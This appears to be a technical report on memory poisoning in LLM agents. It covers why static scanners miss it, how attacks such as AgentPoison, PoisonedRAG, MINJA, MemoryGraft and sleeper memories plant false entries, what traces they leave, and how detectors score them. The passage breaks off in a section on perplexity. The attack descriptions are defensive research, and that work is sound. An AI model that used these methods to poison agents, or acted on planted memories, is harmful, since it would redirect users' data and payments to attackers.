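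None of the three rules reports anything on the corrected endpoint, which takes the tenant from the session and never overwrites a record.

### The detection methods MITRE lists

MITRE recommends static analysis for only one of the three weaknesses.

| Entry | Detection methods | MITRE's effectiveness rating |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-472 | Automated static analysis that connects sources with sinks | High |
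| CWE-1039 | Dynamic analysis with manual interpretation of the results; architecture or design review | None |
| CWE-471 | None | None |

For CWE-472, MITRE rates static analysis "High" and says it can find "some instances", but gives no percentage for either. Hidden form fields are easier for a scanner to find because web frameworks have standard request objects that it can recognise as sources. Arguments that a language model fills in during a tool call have no standard object for the scanner to recognise.

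A scan of the source code can establish that a program calls a classifier and what the program does with the answer. It is of little use for detecting CWE-1039 because the line `classifier(text)` looks the same whether the classifier is robust or easy to mislead. As of version 4.20, MITRE's entry for this weakness, *Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism*, lists dynamic analysis and design review. In dynamic analysis, testers can watch for sudden drops in accuracy or unexpected outputs, and they can check whether inputs fall statistically within the range of the training and test data. In a design review, they compare the predictions of several models.

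In CWE 4.19.1, from January 2026, the CWE-471 entry had no section on detection and offered only remedies such as integrity checks. *Modification of Assumed-Immutable Data (MAID)*, an experimental page on the same weakness in MITRE's D3FEND catalogue of defences, lists no countermeasures. Rule 2 shows that the weakness can still be detected, but a general-purpose tool would need a specification of which data the application treats as fixed. CWE 5.0 is newer, so the current entries may differ.

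### Poison that arrives after the scan

Suppose the corrected code passes all three rules on Monday. On Thursday, North's assistant reads a web page with a false account number for the supplier and saves the number, which breaks none of the rules. Monday's scan could not have found the false number because it wasn't in the source code, and it may not yet have been on the web page.

Agents readily save injected content to persistent memory. *ZoneClaw* (2026) tested agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in four scenarios, each with a user-started and a scheduled setting, and ran 15 trials per setting. The agents always saved the injected content in six of the eight settings, and the rates in the other two were 85% and 63%.

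*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) examines a case in which poison entered through code that was not faulty. GPT-Researcher, an open-source research agent, produced a false report because someone had poisoned a document in its knowledge base. The agent read the document through `loader.load()`, an ordinary call that opens a file. A scanner can flag that call, but the developer has nothing to repair, since the same call reads all the good documents. The warning would also be one of many. Static taint analysis of GPT-Researcher found 1,895 calls that could bring in untrusted content, and 1,518 remained after the analyst used the logs to discard those on irrelevant paths.

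Storage also interrupts the trace. As Cai and colleagues note, poisoning and exploitation usually happen in separate runs, and sometimes the attacker edits the knowledge base without going through the application. The analyser can follow text into the store, but the search that later returns it is in another part of the code, and its result carries no taint label. The analyser can instead label everything that comes out of the store as tainted, but then it treats an approved account number and an attacker's as equally suspect.

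### A language model in the middle of the trace

An agent that saves its own notes adds a further difficulty:

```
page = fetch(url)
note = model("Summarise for later use: " + page)
store.insert(id=new_id(), tenant_id=session.tenant_id,
             source=session.user_id, text=note,
             embedding=embed(note), status="unreviewed")
```

The analyser can follow the page's text into the prompt. For an ordinary function, it would then read the function's code to find which inputs affect the result. A language model's behaviour is in its weights, which no taint analyser can read that way, so the tool's developer has to decide in advance whether model output counts as tainted.

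Tools written for AI applications generally treat model output as untrusted input. According to the summary of earlier research in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), language models may become a new source of untrusted input for existing sinks. In *TaintP2X*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced model output to sensitive operations. They reported such paths in 75 open-source repositories, and developers confirmed seven vulnerabilities and fixed five. LLMArmor, a scanner for Python, treats the parameters of any function marked as an agent's tool as model output because the model chooses their values, according to its makers' page *OWASP LLM Top 10 Coverage*.

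Treating all model output as tainted avoids misses but raises false alarms. Suppose an application has 50 places where model output reaches the memory or another sensitive operation, and three of them lack a check they need. A tool that treats all model output as tainted reports all 50. Its recall, the share of real weaknesses it finds, is 100%, but its precision, the share of its reports that are real weaknesses, is 6%. A tool that treats model output as clean raises no false alarms but finds none of the three. For a memory rule, treating all model output as tainted works even worse than in this example, because agent memory exists to save model output, so the rule would flag every agent that has a memory.

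*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) reports a static analysis of 67 repositories of agent software. The analyser found 23,866 operations that could affect security, such as running commands or writing files. For 9,821 of them (41%), it traced a possible influence from an outside or agent-facing input. Cui then reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours by hand. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and protections or conditions of use made the other 20 harmless in the tests. The 22 were not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate the tool's precision, but they show that a traced path doesn't prove a vulnerability exists.

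Most tools reduce the alarms by looking for checks along the path. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) gives findings inside tool functions a starting confidence of 0.90 and hides anything below 0.30. A recognised check, such as a test of the value's data type, multiplies the confidence by 0.20. On those numbers alone, a line confirming that the note is a string would lower the confidence to 0.18 and hide the finding. Such a test makes some injection attacks on code harder, but it would not catch a false account number, which is also a string.

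A program is easier to analyse if it restricts what it accepts from the model. If it accepts only "safe" or "unsafe", no account number can pass through, though an attacker may still influence which of the two words the model returns. A program can't restrict notes and summaries this way without defeating their purpose.

Many agents also let the model decide which tool to use next. The source code then contains a function that fetches pages and a function that saves memories, but no path from one to the other. An analyser could assume that any tool's output may reach any tool, which means 400 possible connections for an agent with 20 tools. Cai and colleagues exclude such agents, including OpenClaw, and analyse only applications whose code fixes the order of the steps. They say that most existing applications work this way, but agents that manage their own memory often don't.

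### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits all program analysis. If a property concerns what programs do rather than how their text looks, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property.

No analyser can decide, for every program, whether a client's tenant ID can reach the store, because it would then solve the halting problem. Given any program P that doesn't touch the store, we can build a second program that runs P and then writes `request.tenant_id` to the store. The second program makes this forbidden write if and only if P finishes, so the analyser's answer would show whether P ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for all programs.

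The theorem rules out a single method that is right about every program. It doesn't stop anyone from settling the question for `save_memory`, which takes a minute to read. It also doesn't cover facts about a program's text, such as whether a search call has a filter argument, and it allows analysers that make mistakes or sometimes answer "unknown". A designer can have the tool report every flow that might exist and accept false alarms, or report only the flows it can prove and accept misses.

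Approximate tools can be useful even when they are often wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part II* (2025) started with an analyser whose precision on the Linux kernel was 0.1, so nine in ten of its findings were false alarms. A language model then examined the findings under a structured procedure, which raised precision to 0.72 and uncovered vulnerabilities that earlier reviewers had ignored.

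A scan would miss the poisoned web page even without the limits set by Rice's theorem. An analyser that could answer every question about the program's behaviour could establish that some page would make the assistant store a false account number, but this is true of almost any assistant that saves what it reads. The analyser couldn't establish whether such a page will arrive or what the supplier's real account number is, because neither is a property of the program.

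### What the makers of scanners claim

Some toolmakers state that their tools do not cover poisoning. LLMArmor lists data and model poisoning as out of scope because it "Requires runtime monitoring". *Your Vercel AI SDK App vs the OWASP LLM Top 10*, by Peretz, describes the Interlace ESLint rules, which Peretz wrote for JavaScript applications. Peretz claims the rules cover eight of OWASP's ten risks, all but supply-chain attacks and poisoning. For poisoning, the article recommends provenance records and validation when data enters the system. It also warns readers about vendors who claim to cover all ten risks.

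One rule in the same set does require a program to validate the content it retrieves. Peretz lists it under vector and embedding weaknesses and concedes that the linter can only enforce that a validation step exists, not that it works. A validator that returned every text unchanged might therefore satisfy the rule.

Finding a missing step is still worthwhile. Microsoft's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026), a self-assessment of a toolkit for agents, describes MemoryGuard, a module that checks texts before they enter memory. The adapters that connect the toolkit to agent frameworks don't call the module, and six of the ten risks have a similar gap between a detector and the code that should use it. A scan can find such gaps in memory checks with a simple rule that reports every write to memory with no call to `validate_write` before it. Tests on stored entries are needed to determine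 whether the module recognises a poisoned text.

Coverage tables use different numbering, so the same number can refer to different weaknesses. LLM08 is "Excessive Agency" on LLMArmor's list, but in OWASP's 2025 edition it is vector and embedding weaknesses, for which LLMArmor has no row. Microsoft's table follows the 2023 edition and lists MemoryGuard under LLM03, training data poisoning, although the toolkit does not cover training itself.

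Vendors' claims about competing scanners also go out of date. LLMArmor's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2025)* says that standard scanners, including Semgrep, CodeQL and Bandit, don't treat a language model's output or a retrieval step as a source of taint. Vendors have since started to add rules for AI applications. AWS's *October 2025 change log* (2025) lists new Python rules for prompt injection and for careless handling of model output. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0 adds Kotlin 2.4.0 support and AI prompt injection detection* (2026) announced a query that finds untrusted input in system prompts in JavaScript and TypeScript code. That query can help against injected instructions, but it would miss the forged tenant ID, which never enters a system prompt.

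### Measured precision and recall

Two studies from 2026 give precision and recall for scans of agent code. Zhang and colleagues compared their tool with Semgrep and Bandit on 22 samples containing 42 known vulnerabilities. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* tested ways of confirming 848 possible code vulnerabilities that a first screening had flagged in skills, which are packages that add abilities to an agent.

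| Study | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Agent Audit | 87.0% | 95.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Semgrep | 100% | 23.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Bandit | 100% | 29.7% |
| *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* | Static filter | 41.9% | 99.7% |
| *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* | Language model reads the lines around the operation | 60.0% | 90.5% |
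| *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* | Language model reads the whole function | 66.5% | 63.5% |

Agent Audit's lead is partly due to the choice of test cases. Its developers built the benchmark, and 22 of the 42 vulnerabilities are configuration errors or exposed credentials, of which Semgrep found one. Bandit's recall was calculated on 37 cases, and its 11 hits would be 26% of all 42. The benchmark also has no category for memory stores, so the 95% doesn't cover forged tenant IDs or overwritten records. The sinks Zhang and colleagues name are code execution, system commands and database queries, and their tool follows data only within a single function. It would lose track of the tenant ID if one function read the request and another wrote to the store.

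In the study of skills, asking a language model to confirm the findings removed false alarms but also discarded real vulnerabilities. When the model read the whole function, it discarded more than a third of the real vulnerabilities. The researchers concluded that no automatic method was precise enough and reviewed every flagged case by hand. The recall figures in the table cover only vulnerabilities that the screening had flagged. An earlier filter had excluded 15,320 skills containing code. The researchers estimate that about 39 of those were vulnerable, which puts that filter's recall at roughly 89%.

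Results from conventional software vary just as widely. *QASecClaw* (2026) ran Semgrep on OWASP's web application benchmark, where it wrongly flagged 42.3% of the harmless cases. A language model that reviewed the findings cut this to 4.8% with little loss of recall. On 190 Android test cases, *Towards LLM-Enhanced Android Taint Analysis* (2026) found that FlowDroid, an established taint analyser, had a precision of 83% but missed more than half of the known flows, while an approach based on a language model found up to 95%. Such benchmarks consist of cases with known answers, and the language model did much worse when reviewing real skills.

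A scanner's precision can also be high simply because most of the code is insecure. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested scanners on programs written by language models. On one benchmark, 80% to 83% of the programs they flagged were insecure, but so were 81% to 87% of all the programs, which means that picking programs at random would have done as well.

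## How do attackers get entries into a store, and what traces do they leave?

A scan of the source code can't find a false account number that arrives later on a web page, so a defender has to look for it in the store or in what the agent does. The traces an attacker leaves depend largely on how they got the entry in. Poisoning the memory by chatting with the agent leaves a log of the attacker's messages, which writing directly to the database does not.

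### Writing directly to the store

Writing directly to the store requires the most access, such as a database password, an administrator's account or code running on the machine that holds the memory files. AgentPoison, an attack that Zhaorun Chen, Zhen Xiang and colleagues published in 2024, assumes such access. The attacker adds a few records that pair a trigger phrase with a harmful action. An optimiser chooses the phrase so that any query containing it gets an embedding close to the planted records and far from everything else, which means other queries almost never retrieve them. The paper reported an average success rate above 80% when fewer than one record in a thousand was malicious, with almost no loss in ordinary performance.

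The attacker also has to get the trigger into somebody's query. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) objects that outsiders often can't edit the memory or add words to another user's request.

Memory systems that extract and rewrite what they store present a second obstacle. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, adapted AgentPoison to work through conversation and tested it on such systems. A personal assistant gave the attacker's answer to 72% of triggered queries with a plain store, but only 2% with Mem0. The extracting model tended to drop the trigger as noise, reword it, or file it separately from the harmful content. However, an attack that Wang and colleagues designed for these systems gets through them in most trials, so extraction mainly stops attackers who haven't planned for it.

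After a direct write, the store contains a record that no session produced. If the application logs every save, comparing the log with the store reveals the extra record, unless the attacker could change the log too. The embeddings may also reveal the attack, since AgentPoison works by placing its records close together and apart from the rest. Ordinary use reveals very little, because the agent behaves normally until the trigger appears.

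### Planting a document

PoisonedRAG, which Wei Zou and colleagues published in 2024, requires only that a text reaches the collection, for example through a wiki that anyone can edit. The attacker chooses a question and the wrong answer they want the system to give. Two conditions must then hold. The retrieval condition is that the planted text ranks among the k entries returned for that question. The generation condition is that the model gives the attacker's answer after reading the text. The chance that the text causes the wrong answer is therefore:

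P(wrong answer) = P(retrieved) × P(wrong answer | retrieved)

A poisoned text works only if the store returns it and it then misleads the model. If the store returns the text in 90% of trials and it misleads the model in 60% of those, the attack succeeds in 54%. A text that only repeats the question would rank high but wouldn't change the answer, and a persuasive article on another subject would never reach the model. Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question in databases of millions of texts and got the wrong answer about 90% of the time.

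Both conditions tend to leave traces. A planted text has to resemble the question to rank high, and the simplest version of the attack repeats the question word for word. The text also has to state the false answer clearly to mislead the model. Five texts that agree with one another and contradict the rest of the collection stand out as a group, too.

Later attacks removed some of these traces. As Srivastava and He summarise them, Phantom needs one document, which the store returns only when the query contains a trigger, and CorruptRAG needs one text and no trigger. Because each attack plants a single text, there is no group of texts to notice. Jamming attacks plant a document that makes the model refuse to answer certain questions, and users are more likely to notice a refusal than a wrong answer.

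### Documents that an agent turns into memories

When an agent writes its own memory, the attacker must get the agent to save the text before these two conditions matter. MPBench, the benchmark by Dash and colleagues, sorts the ways of doing this into six classes. Strong-signal attacks contain wording that a classifier could recognise, such as a command to remember something, while weak-signal attacks read like ordinary content.

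| Attack class | What the attacker supplies | Signal | Written to memory, OpenClaw | Written to memory, Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command insertion | An instruction to remember something | Strong | 18.3% | 42.7% |
| Conditional command insertion | An instruction that takes effect when the user gives a common reply such as "yes" | Strong | 67.9% | 76.0% |
| Salience-driven compaction poisoning | A claim repeated until a summariser treats it as important | Strong | 45.1% | 85.2% |
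| Policy-conformant fact injection | A false statement worded as useful information | Weak | 8.3% | 64.5% |
| False precedent insertion | An invented record of a successful task | Weak | 31.7% | 73.3% |
| Skill-procedure insertion | A task whose steps the agent saves as a reusable procedure | Weak | Not applicable | 58.3% |

OpenClaw stored few of the false facts, while Hermes stored most of them, which Dash and colleagues attribute to Hermes's more permissive policy on what to keep. Prompt-injection detectors were also worse at catching weak-signal attacks. The best one caught 84% of the strong-signal attacks but only 43% of the weak-signal ones. In one weak-signal example, a network manual includes a web address where staff are supposed to re-enter their passwords. The sentence contains no instruction to the agent, and only the address is wrong, so a defender would have to check it against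 a list of the company's real addresses.

MemoryGraft, an attack by Srivastava and He, plants false precedents in an agent's memory. They tested it on MetaGPT's DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent, running on GPT-4o. The attacker supplies a note that looks like documentation, and the agent reads it and runs the code it contains. The code builds a memory store with 100 sound records and ten that recommend unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping validation or uploading data to an outside address. When the agent then received 12 ordinary requests, it retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (48%) were poisoned, although poisoned records made up only 9% of the store.

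Those figures cover only retrieval, and Srivastava and He didn't measure how often the agent then took the shortcuts. The attacker's note also supplied the 100 sound records, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would retrieve ten false records from among memories of months of real work. An agent that doesn't run code it finds in documents would not have built the store.

The best evidence of MemoryGraft is that each false record describes a success with no matching run in the agent's logs. The tags in the published examples are a more obvious sign. The poisoned records are tagged "validated" and "safe", while the legitimate records printed beside them are tagged "best-practice". A search for those tags would quickly find the poisoned records, but an attacker can easily change the tags.

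Attackers can also plant entries by email. In tests by Torres and colleagues, nearly all the malicious messages reached memory, and the attack influenced a later task in about 60% of cases on average. In one scenario, an email claims that a colleague's address has changed, and the agent later sends that colleague's mail to the attacker. Torres and colleagues distinguish outsiders from insiders such as contractors, who can mention real projects and names. An insider's text is harder to recognise as false, but the memory system could still record its sender.

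One planted text can also produce more than one poisoned record. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) add a malicious text to a single tool result and follow it through later sessions. Their benchmark has 155 series of tasks and supports five memory systems, all of which proved vulnerable. They distinguish persistence, in which the agent retrieves the original poisoned record again, from propagation, in which later writes put the poison into other records. To identify the originals, they compare the memory before and after the session in which the poison arrived and look for poisoned records that are new or changed. Defenders can do the same if they keep snapshots of the memory.

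### Sleeper memories

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack called sleeper memory poisoning. A user asks an assistant about a document, web page or code repository that an attacker has altered. The assistant then saves a false memory about the user, for instance that they always want exported files uploaded to a certain server. The memory has no visible effect until the subject comes up in a later conversation.

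The researchers measured the writing, retrieval and use of false memories separately. To test writing, they gave six models 700 pairs, each with a document and a false memory. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings and code. Of the false memories, 500 concerned the assistant's behaviour in conversation and 200 concerned its actions as an agent. To test retrieval and use, they mixed 400 of the false memories with harmless ones and started new sessions without the original documents. Half of the requests in these sessions were related to the false memory.

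The table gives results for assistants that save memories with their own tool. The two columns on use include only cases where the poisoned memory was in the model's context and the request was related to it.

| Model | False memory written: behaviour | False memory written: agent action | False memory used: behaviour | False memory used: agent action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
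| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

The results in *Hidden in Memory* show that the 60% to 89% in the last column are rates of use after retrieval, although the paper's introduction describes them as retrieval rates.

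Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved false memories about agent actions in only 6.5% of cases, but once such a memory was in its context, it followed it in 60% of cases. The retrieval rate was 94%, and multiplying the three rates gives an end-to-end rate of about 4%. Across the models, Pulipaka and colleagues report end-to-end rates of 3% to 66% for agent actions on related requests.

The software around the model also affects how many false memories it saves. GPT-5.5 saved nearly every false memory in a set-up modelled on OpenAI's product, but fewer in set-ups that imitated Anthropic's or Google's way of presenting documents and memory tools. A result from one product may therefore not hold for another that uses the same model.

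### Why tests need related questions

The memory manager in the study returned the poisoned memory for 90% to 98% of related requests but only 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. Even when the memory was retrieved for an unrelated request, the model seldom acted on it. A general test of an assistant's behaviour can therefore miss a poisoned memory.

In DeepSeek V4-Pro's results for behaviour memories, the retrieval rate for an unrelated request was 5% and the rate of use after retrieval was 6%, so the chance of seeing an effect is 0.05 × 0.06, or 0.3%. If a tester asks 20 unrelated questions and the results are independent, the chance of seeing at least one effect is 1 − 0.997²⁰, or about 6%. For a related request, the two rates were 95% and 85%, so a single question has a 0.95 × 0.85, or 81%, chance of showing an effect.

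A tester should therefore start from the stored entries. For each entry, they can write a few requests it would be relevant to and watch what the agent says and does. This requires a complete list of the entries and, for a large store, many runs. It also can't show that an entry is harmless, since the tester may not think of the request that would trigger it.

A sleeper attack is easier to recognise in the document that planted it than in the store. The document contains an instruction that gets the assistant to save the memory, while the memory itself may be one unremarkable sentence about the user's preferences. Deleting the document after processing therefore destroys the better evidence. Another clue is a stored preference that the user never expressed. If the assistant saved a preference while summarising somebody else's document, that is a good reason to ask the user about it.

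### Poisoning a memory through conversation

Any user can carry out MINJA, an attack by Dong and colleagues, by asking the agent questions, provided that all users share one memory. The attacker doesn't need to plant a document. EHRAgent, one of the agents they attacked, answers questions about health records. It stores each question with the reasoning and code used to answer it, and retrieves similar past questions as examples.

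The attacker asks about patient A and adds a remark that A's data is now stored under patient B. The agent looks up B and saves the exchange. The attacker then repeats the question, shortening the remark each time. The agent keeps looking up B because its memory contains examples of doing so. Eventually the memory holds an ordinary question about A with a worked answer about B, and when a doctor asks something similar, the agent follows that example.

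Dong and colleagues also tested a web-shopping agent and a question-answering agent. For each pair of patients, medicines or products, they mixed 15 attack queries with 50 ordinary ones, and for the question-answering agent they mixed 10 with 30. On average, the agents produced the attacker's reasoning for 98.2% of the attack queries and 76.8% of the victims' later questions. The rate for victims' questions ranged from 57% on MIMIC-III, a set of hospital records, to 98.9% for the shopping agent running on GPT-4o. Performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed, except for the question-answering agent, which lost ten percentage points.

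Giving each user a separate memory keeps an attacker from adding entries to a victim's memory directly, though Dong and colleagues point out that the attacker could still take over the victim's account. They also found that poisoned and harmless records were mixed together in the embedding space, so a record's position is little help in telling whether it is poisoned.

The content gives a defender more evidence. The stored question names one patient and the reasoning names another. The query log contains a run of nearly identical questions that get shorter, although an attacker with several accounts could spread them across those accounts. When the attack takes effect, the agent queries the database for a patient the user never mentioned. Hospitals sometimes merge two patient records, so the mismatch alone doesn't prove an attack, but staff can check it against the official register.

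### MINJA in a memory with correct records

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026), Sunil, Sinha and colleagues argue that Dong and colleagues tested MINJA under idealised conditions, with little existing memory and fixed retrieval settings. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues ran their own tests on a health-record agent, using one pair of patients and 50 versions of the attacker's remark.

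When the agent's memory was empty, the attack succeeded in 62% of trials on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B. Storing six correct records before the attack, two of them about the victim, reduced success to about 7% on GPT-4o-mini and zero on Llama. Using four attack queries instead of two made no significant difference. Having the agent retrieve ten records instead of three significantly increased success, to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama.

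These results show that MINJA's main figures don't apply to every memory, but six records are still very few. Sunil and colleagues expect real hospital systems with millions of records to be much harder to attack, but their experiment can't confirm this. Their agent also ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, while Dong and colleagues used embeddings. Under edit distance, correct records about the same patient ranked above the attacker's longer texts.

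The two correct records about the victim probably mattered more than the size of the memory. Dong and colleagues had already varied the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100. The attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on MIMIC-III, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on eICU, another set of hospital records, and it barely changed for the shopping agent. A patient with no earlier records may therefore be poorly protected even in a very large memory.

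Sunil and colleagues also proposed two defences. One screens the agent's inputs and outputs. They report detailed results for the other, which gives each candidate record a trust score between 0 and 1 and stores only those that score high enough. With GPT-4o-mini, this filter rejected all 23 records that reached it, including harmless ones, so the agent could not learn from experience. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 records, and 54 of those 82 were poisoned.

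All 82 records had a perfect score of 1.0, so a second filter, which drops records scoring below 0.5 at retrieval, would have removed none of them. The scores came largely from the model's own judgement, and a well-worded justification was enough to produce high confidence. Sunil and colleagues suggest checking any redirection from one patient to another against a database that the agent can't change. That would work for patient numbers, but many memories, such as a user's preferences, have no official database to check against.

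### Cases outside the laboratory

In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that attackers could use web pages and documents to plant memories in ChatGPT. One of his planted memories made the ChatGPT app for macOS send the user's later messages to a server he controlled. OpenAI blocked that way of sending data in September 2024, but outside text could still create memories. ChatGPT displayed a notice when it saved a memory, and users could read their saved memories, so an attentive user could have noticed the attack.

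Cisco's researchers demonstrated an attack called MemoryTrap on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A malicious software package ran code during installation and changed the agent's memory files, which later sessions loaded as trusted guidance. The attacker wrote to the memory directly but needed no password, because the user installed the package. The trace is a change to a memory file by a program other than the agent. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

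In February 2026, Microsoft's Defender security team reported that companies were trying to influence AI assistants' memories. Some websites had "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened an assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asked for a summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. These counts don't measure how many assistants saved the recommendation or how many users acted on it. Because the prompt is part of the link, mail filters and browser logs can record it.

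Pulipaka and colleagues also tried their attack on live products. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi in 22 of 25. These results show that the attack carries over to real products, but the researchers had selected attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so the figures don't measure how often a new attack would succeed.

There is much less evidence that attackers use the technique than that it works. Of the cases described here, only Microsoft's involves people other than researchers, and their aim was promotion. Dash and colleagues list further "real-world incidents" involving Gemini and Amazon Bedrock, but those too were demonstrations by security researchers. The public record doesn't show whether criminals are using memory poisoning. They may be doing so unnoticed, since a false memory can look ordinary and cause harm weeks later.

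### Traces by attack

The metadata traces in this table exist only if the system records who or what wrote each entry, when, in which session and from which source.

| Attack | Access needed | Text | Embedding | Metadata | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | Write access to the store, and a way to get the trigger into a query | An odd phrase paired with a harmful action | Planted records lie close together, apart from the rest | No session produced the record | Harm only when the trigger appears |
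| PoisonedRAG | A document that the system takes in | Repeats a likely question and contradicts other documents | Very close to one question | Unfamiliar author or source | Wrong answer to the targeted question |
| False fact in a message or web page | A text that the agent reads | A plausible statement, often with an address or number that staff can check | No distinctive trace known | The source is an outsider | The agent uses a new address or account |
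| MemoryGraft | A file that the agent reads and whose code it runs | A success story that recommends an unsafe shortcut | Close to common tasks | No logged run matches the claimed success | The agent skips checks or sends data out |
| Sleeper memory | A document that a user asks about | An instruction in the document, but a plain sentence in the store | Close to related requests | Saved in a session in which the user never stated the preference | Changes mainly on related requests |
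| MINJA | An ordinary account and a shared memory | The question names one patient and the reasoning another | Mixed in with harmless records | A run of similar queries that get shorter | Lookup of a patient whom the user didn't mention |
| MemPoison | Conversation with the agent or a text that it reads, and a trigger in a later query | An unfamiliar name tied to a false claim | Apart from harmless records | The session in which the claim arrived | Harm only when the trigger appears |
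| MemoryTrap | A malicious package that the user installs | Unsafe guidance in a memory file | None, because the agent loads the file without a search | Another program changed the file | Unsafe advice in later sessions |
| Planted recommendation | A link that the user clicks | A request to remember a company as trustworthy | No distinctive trace known | A link with a ready-made prompt in mail or browser logs | The assistant favours that company |

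## Can a poisoned entry be recognised from its text or its embedding?

Several of these attacks leave traces in the entry itself, such as a command to remember something or an embedding unusually close to one question. A detector can look for them before an entry is stored or scan the entries already in the store. Most detectors compute a score for each entry and flag it if the score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more poisoned entries but also flags more harmless ones.

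### Rules for suspicious wording

The simplest detectors search for fixed patterns. OWASP's Agent Memory Guard, for example, screens every read and write between an agent and its memory. It checks for leaked passwords and personal data, phrases typical of prompt injection, changes to protected fields, and entries of unusual size. The operator decides in advance whether the program blocks a flagged entry, quarantines it, removes part of it or lets it through.

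According to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*, the program had a recall of 92.5% and a precision of 100% on 55 test cases. It caught 37 of 40 attacks and raised no false alarms on 15 harmless texts. Fifteen texts are too few to measure the false-alarm rate, because a detector that wrongly flags 18% of harmless texts would still flag none of the 15 about one time in twenty.

Such rules suit the strong-signal attacks in the benchmark by Dash and colleagues, which can be recognised from their wording. But the rules also match ordinary user requests, such as "from now on, send me PDFs".

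Hidden text needs a different rule. *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan's post for the security company Forcepoint, describes a web page with a paragraph that the browser doesn't display. The program that prepares the page for the model extracts all the text, so the agent reads a sentence that its user never sees. A rule could flag differences between the displayed text and the extracted text. It would have to run while the page is still available, because the stored record is plain text that doesn't show whether its source was hidden. It would also flag many harmless pages, since websites routinely hide menus and labels for screen readers.

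### Risk scores and contradictions

Faizan proposes a "memory risk engine" that adds up points before the agent stores a record. The engine also rates the source as low, medium or high risk, but Faizan gives no point values for these ratings.

| Signal | Points |
|---|---|
| Wording meant to shape later behaviour | 30 |
| A domain, contact or vendor that is new to the organisation | 30 |
| A contradiction with an existing memory | 40 |
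| A sensitive subject, such as payment instructions or bank details | 20 |

In Faizan's example, the hidden paragraph names ABC Travel Support as the official provider for emergency bookings, while the agent's memory lists the company's own travel portal. The new vendor and the contradiction add up to 70 points, the same score as in Faizan's sample record. The engine would hold the record until the user confirms it.

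Forcepoint has published no detection rate or false positive rate for this scheme, and Faizan calls the accompanying code a proof of concept. The code also uses a different scale, which adds 25 points for each of four word patterns and 25 more if no user has confirmed the memory. It rejects any memory that reaches 50. It would therefore reject an unconfirmed note that the airline's support desk opens at nine, because "support" matches one of the patterns. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, from August 2026, adds that scoring makes poisoning harder but doesn't change what an agent treats as true once a false record gets through.

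There are measurements for a similar contradiction check. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested it on a benchmark of 1,227 attacks called *MemPoison*, which is separate from the attack of the same name by Wang and colleagues. Their check compares a new record with each trusted memory:

risk = 0.45 × overlap + 0.35 × mismatch + 0.20 × update wording

Overlap is the share of words the two texts have in common. Mismatch is 1 if they give different domains, email addresses or similar details. Update wording is 1 if the new text contains a word such as "replace" or "switch". The check computes the risk against each trusted memory and rejects the record if the highest risk exceeds 0.58.

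Suppose the memory holds an invoice address for a supplier called Harlow, and a new text contains an instruction to replace it with another. If the overlap is 0.6, the risk is 0.27 + 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.82, and the check rejects the text. It would also reject the text if Harlow really had moved, because it detects a conflict without establishing which record is true. It can detect a conflict only if there is already a trusted record on the same subject. If the false address arrives first and becomes trusted, the check will later reject the correct one.

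Without a defence, a false record planted directly in memory gave the attacker the intended answer in 45.4% of cases, averaged over ten models. The contradiction check reduced this to 4.8%. Gao and colleagues set their adjustable thresholds so that the filters would keep 85% of harmless records. The agents' accuracy on ordinary tasks hardly fell, but those tasks relied on background records that the contradiction check let in without examination, so it is hard to tell how much the check impairs legitimate use. When Gao and colleagues rejected every new record in a separate test, attacks succeeded in only 3.7% of cases, but the agents answered just 2.2% of questions that depended on a legitimate update.

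### Perplexity and duplicate filters

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. The model reads the text one token at a time and gives each token wᵢ a probability based on the tokens before it. For n tokens, the perplexity is:

PPL = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

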